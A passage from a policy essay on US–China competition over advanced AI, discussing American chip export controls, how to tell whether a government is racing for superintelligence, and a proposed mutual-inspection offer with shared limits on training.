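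CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the chip controls are really about advanced AI. Chinese leaders who agree will see the controls as an attempt to win the race and will find an American promise of restraint less believable. The Commerce Department announced further restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade, but a country could end the restrictions by joining. China has no similar way to end American chip controls, so they mainly slow one competitor. The controls would become an incentive to cooperate if Washington specified what China would have to do to get the chips, such as accepting inspectors and a shared limit on training.

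### How to tell if a country is racing for superintelligence

Most of the visible competition over AI would look the same whether or not a government was trying to build superintelligence. A few observations would help to distinguish the two cases.

| Observation | Why it would suggest a race for superintelligence | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government pools its companies' chips in one project | It would be giving up ordinary business for speed | No public sign of this in either country |
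| Developers move chips from customers to research | Spreading AI through industry needs chips for customers | Stronger for American companies than for Chinese ones |
| Companies stop releasing their best models openly | They would no longer want to help rivals | Leading American models are closed; Chinese companies still release strong open ones |
| A country short of chips buys all it can | Speed would matter more than self-reliance | China has ordered few H200s |
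| A government rejects a slowdown that both sides could inspect | Fear of the other side would no longer explain its racing | Neither government has publicly offered one |

Most of these signs are ambiguous. A company that is behind may release its models openly to win customers, and China may be turning down H200s to prepare for a longer race. Anyone running a secret project would also try to hide the first two signs.

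An offer of mutual inspection would reveal more, although a government might refuse it for fear of spying. If China accepted inspectors and a shared limit, it would be hard to keep claiming that China will never stop, but if it refused a fair offer, Americans who want to race would have much better evidence than they have now. The same test applies to the United States. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but neither government has announced plans to discuss such an offer there.
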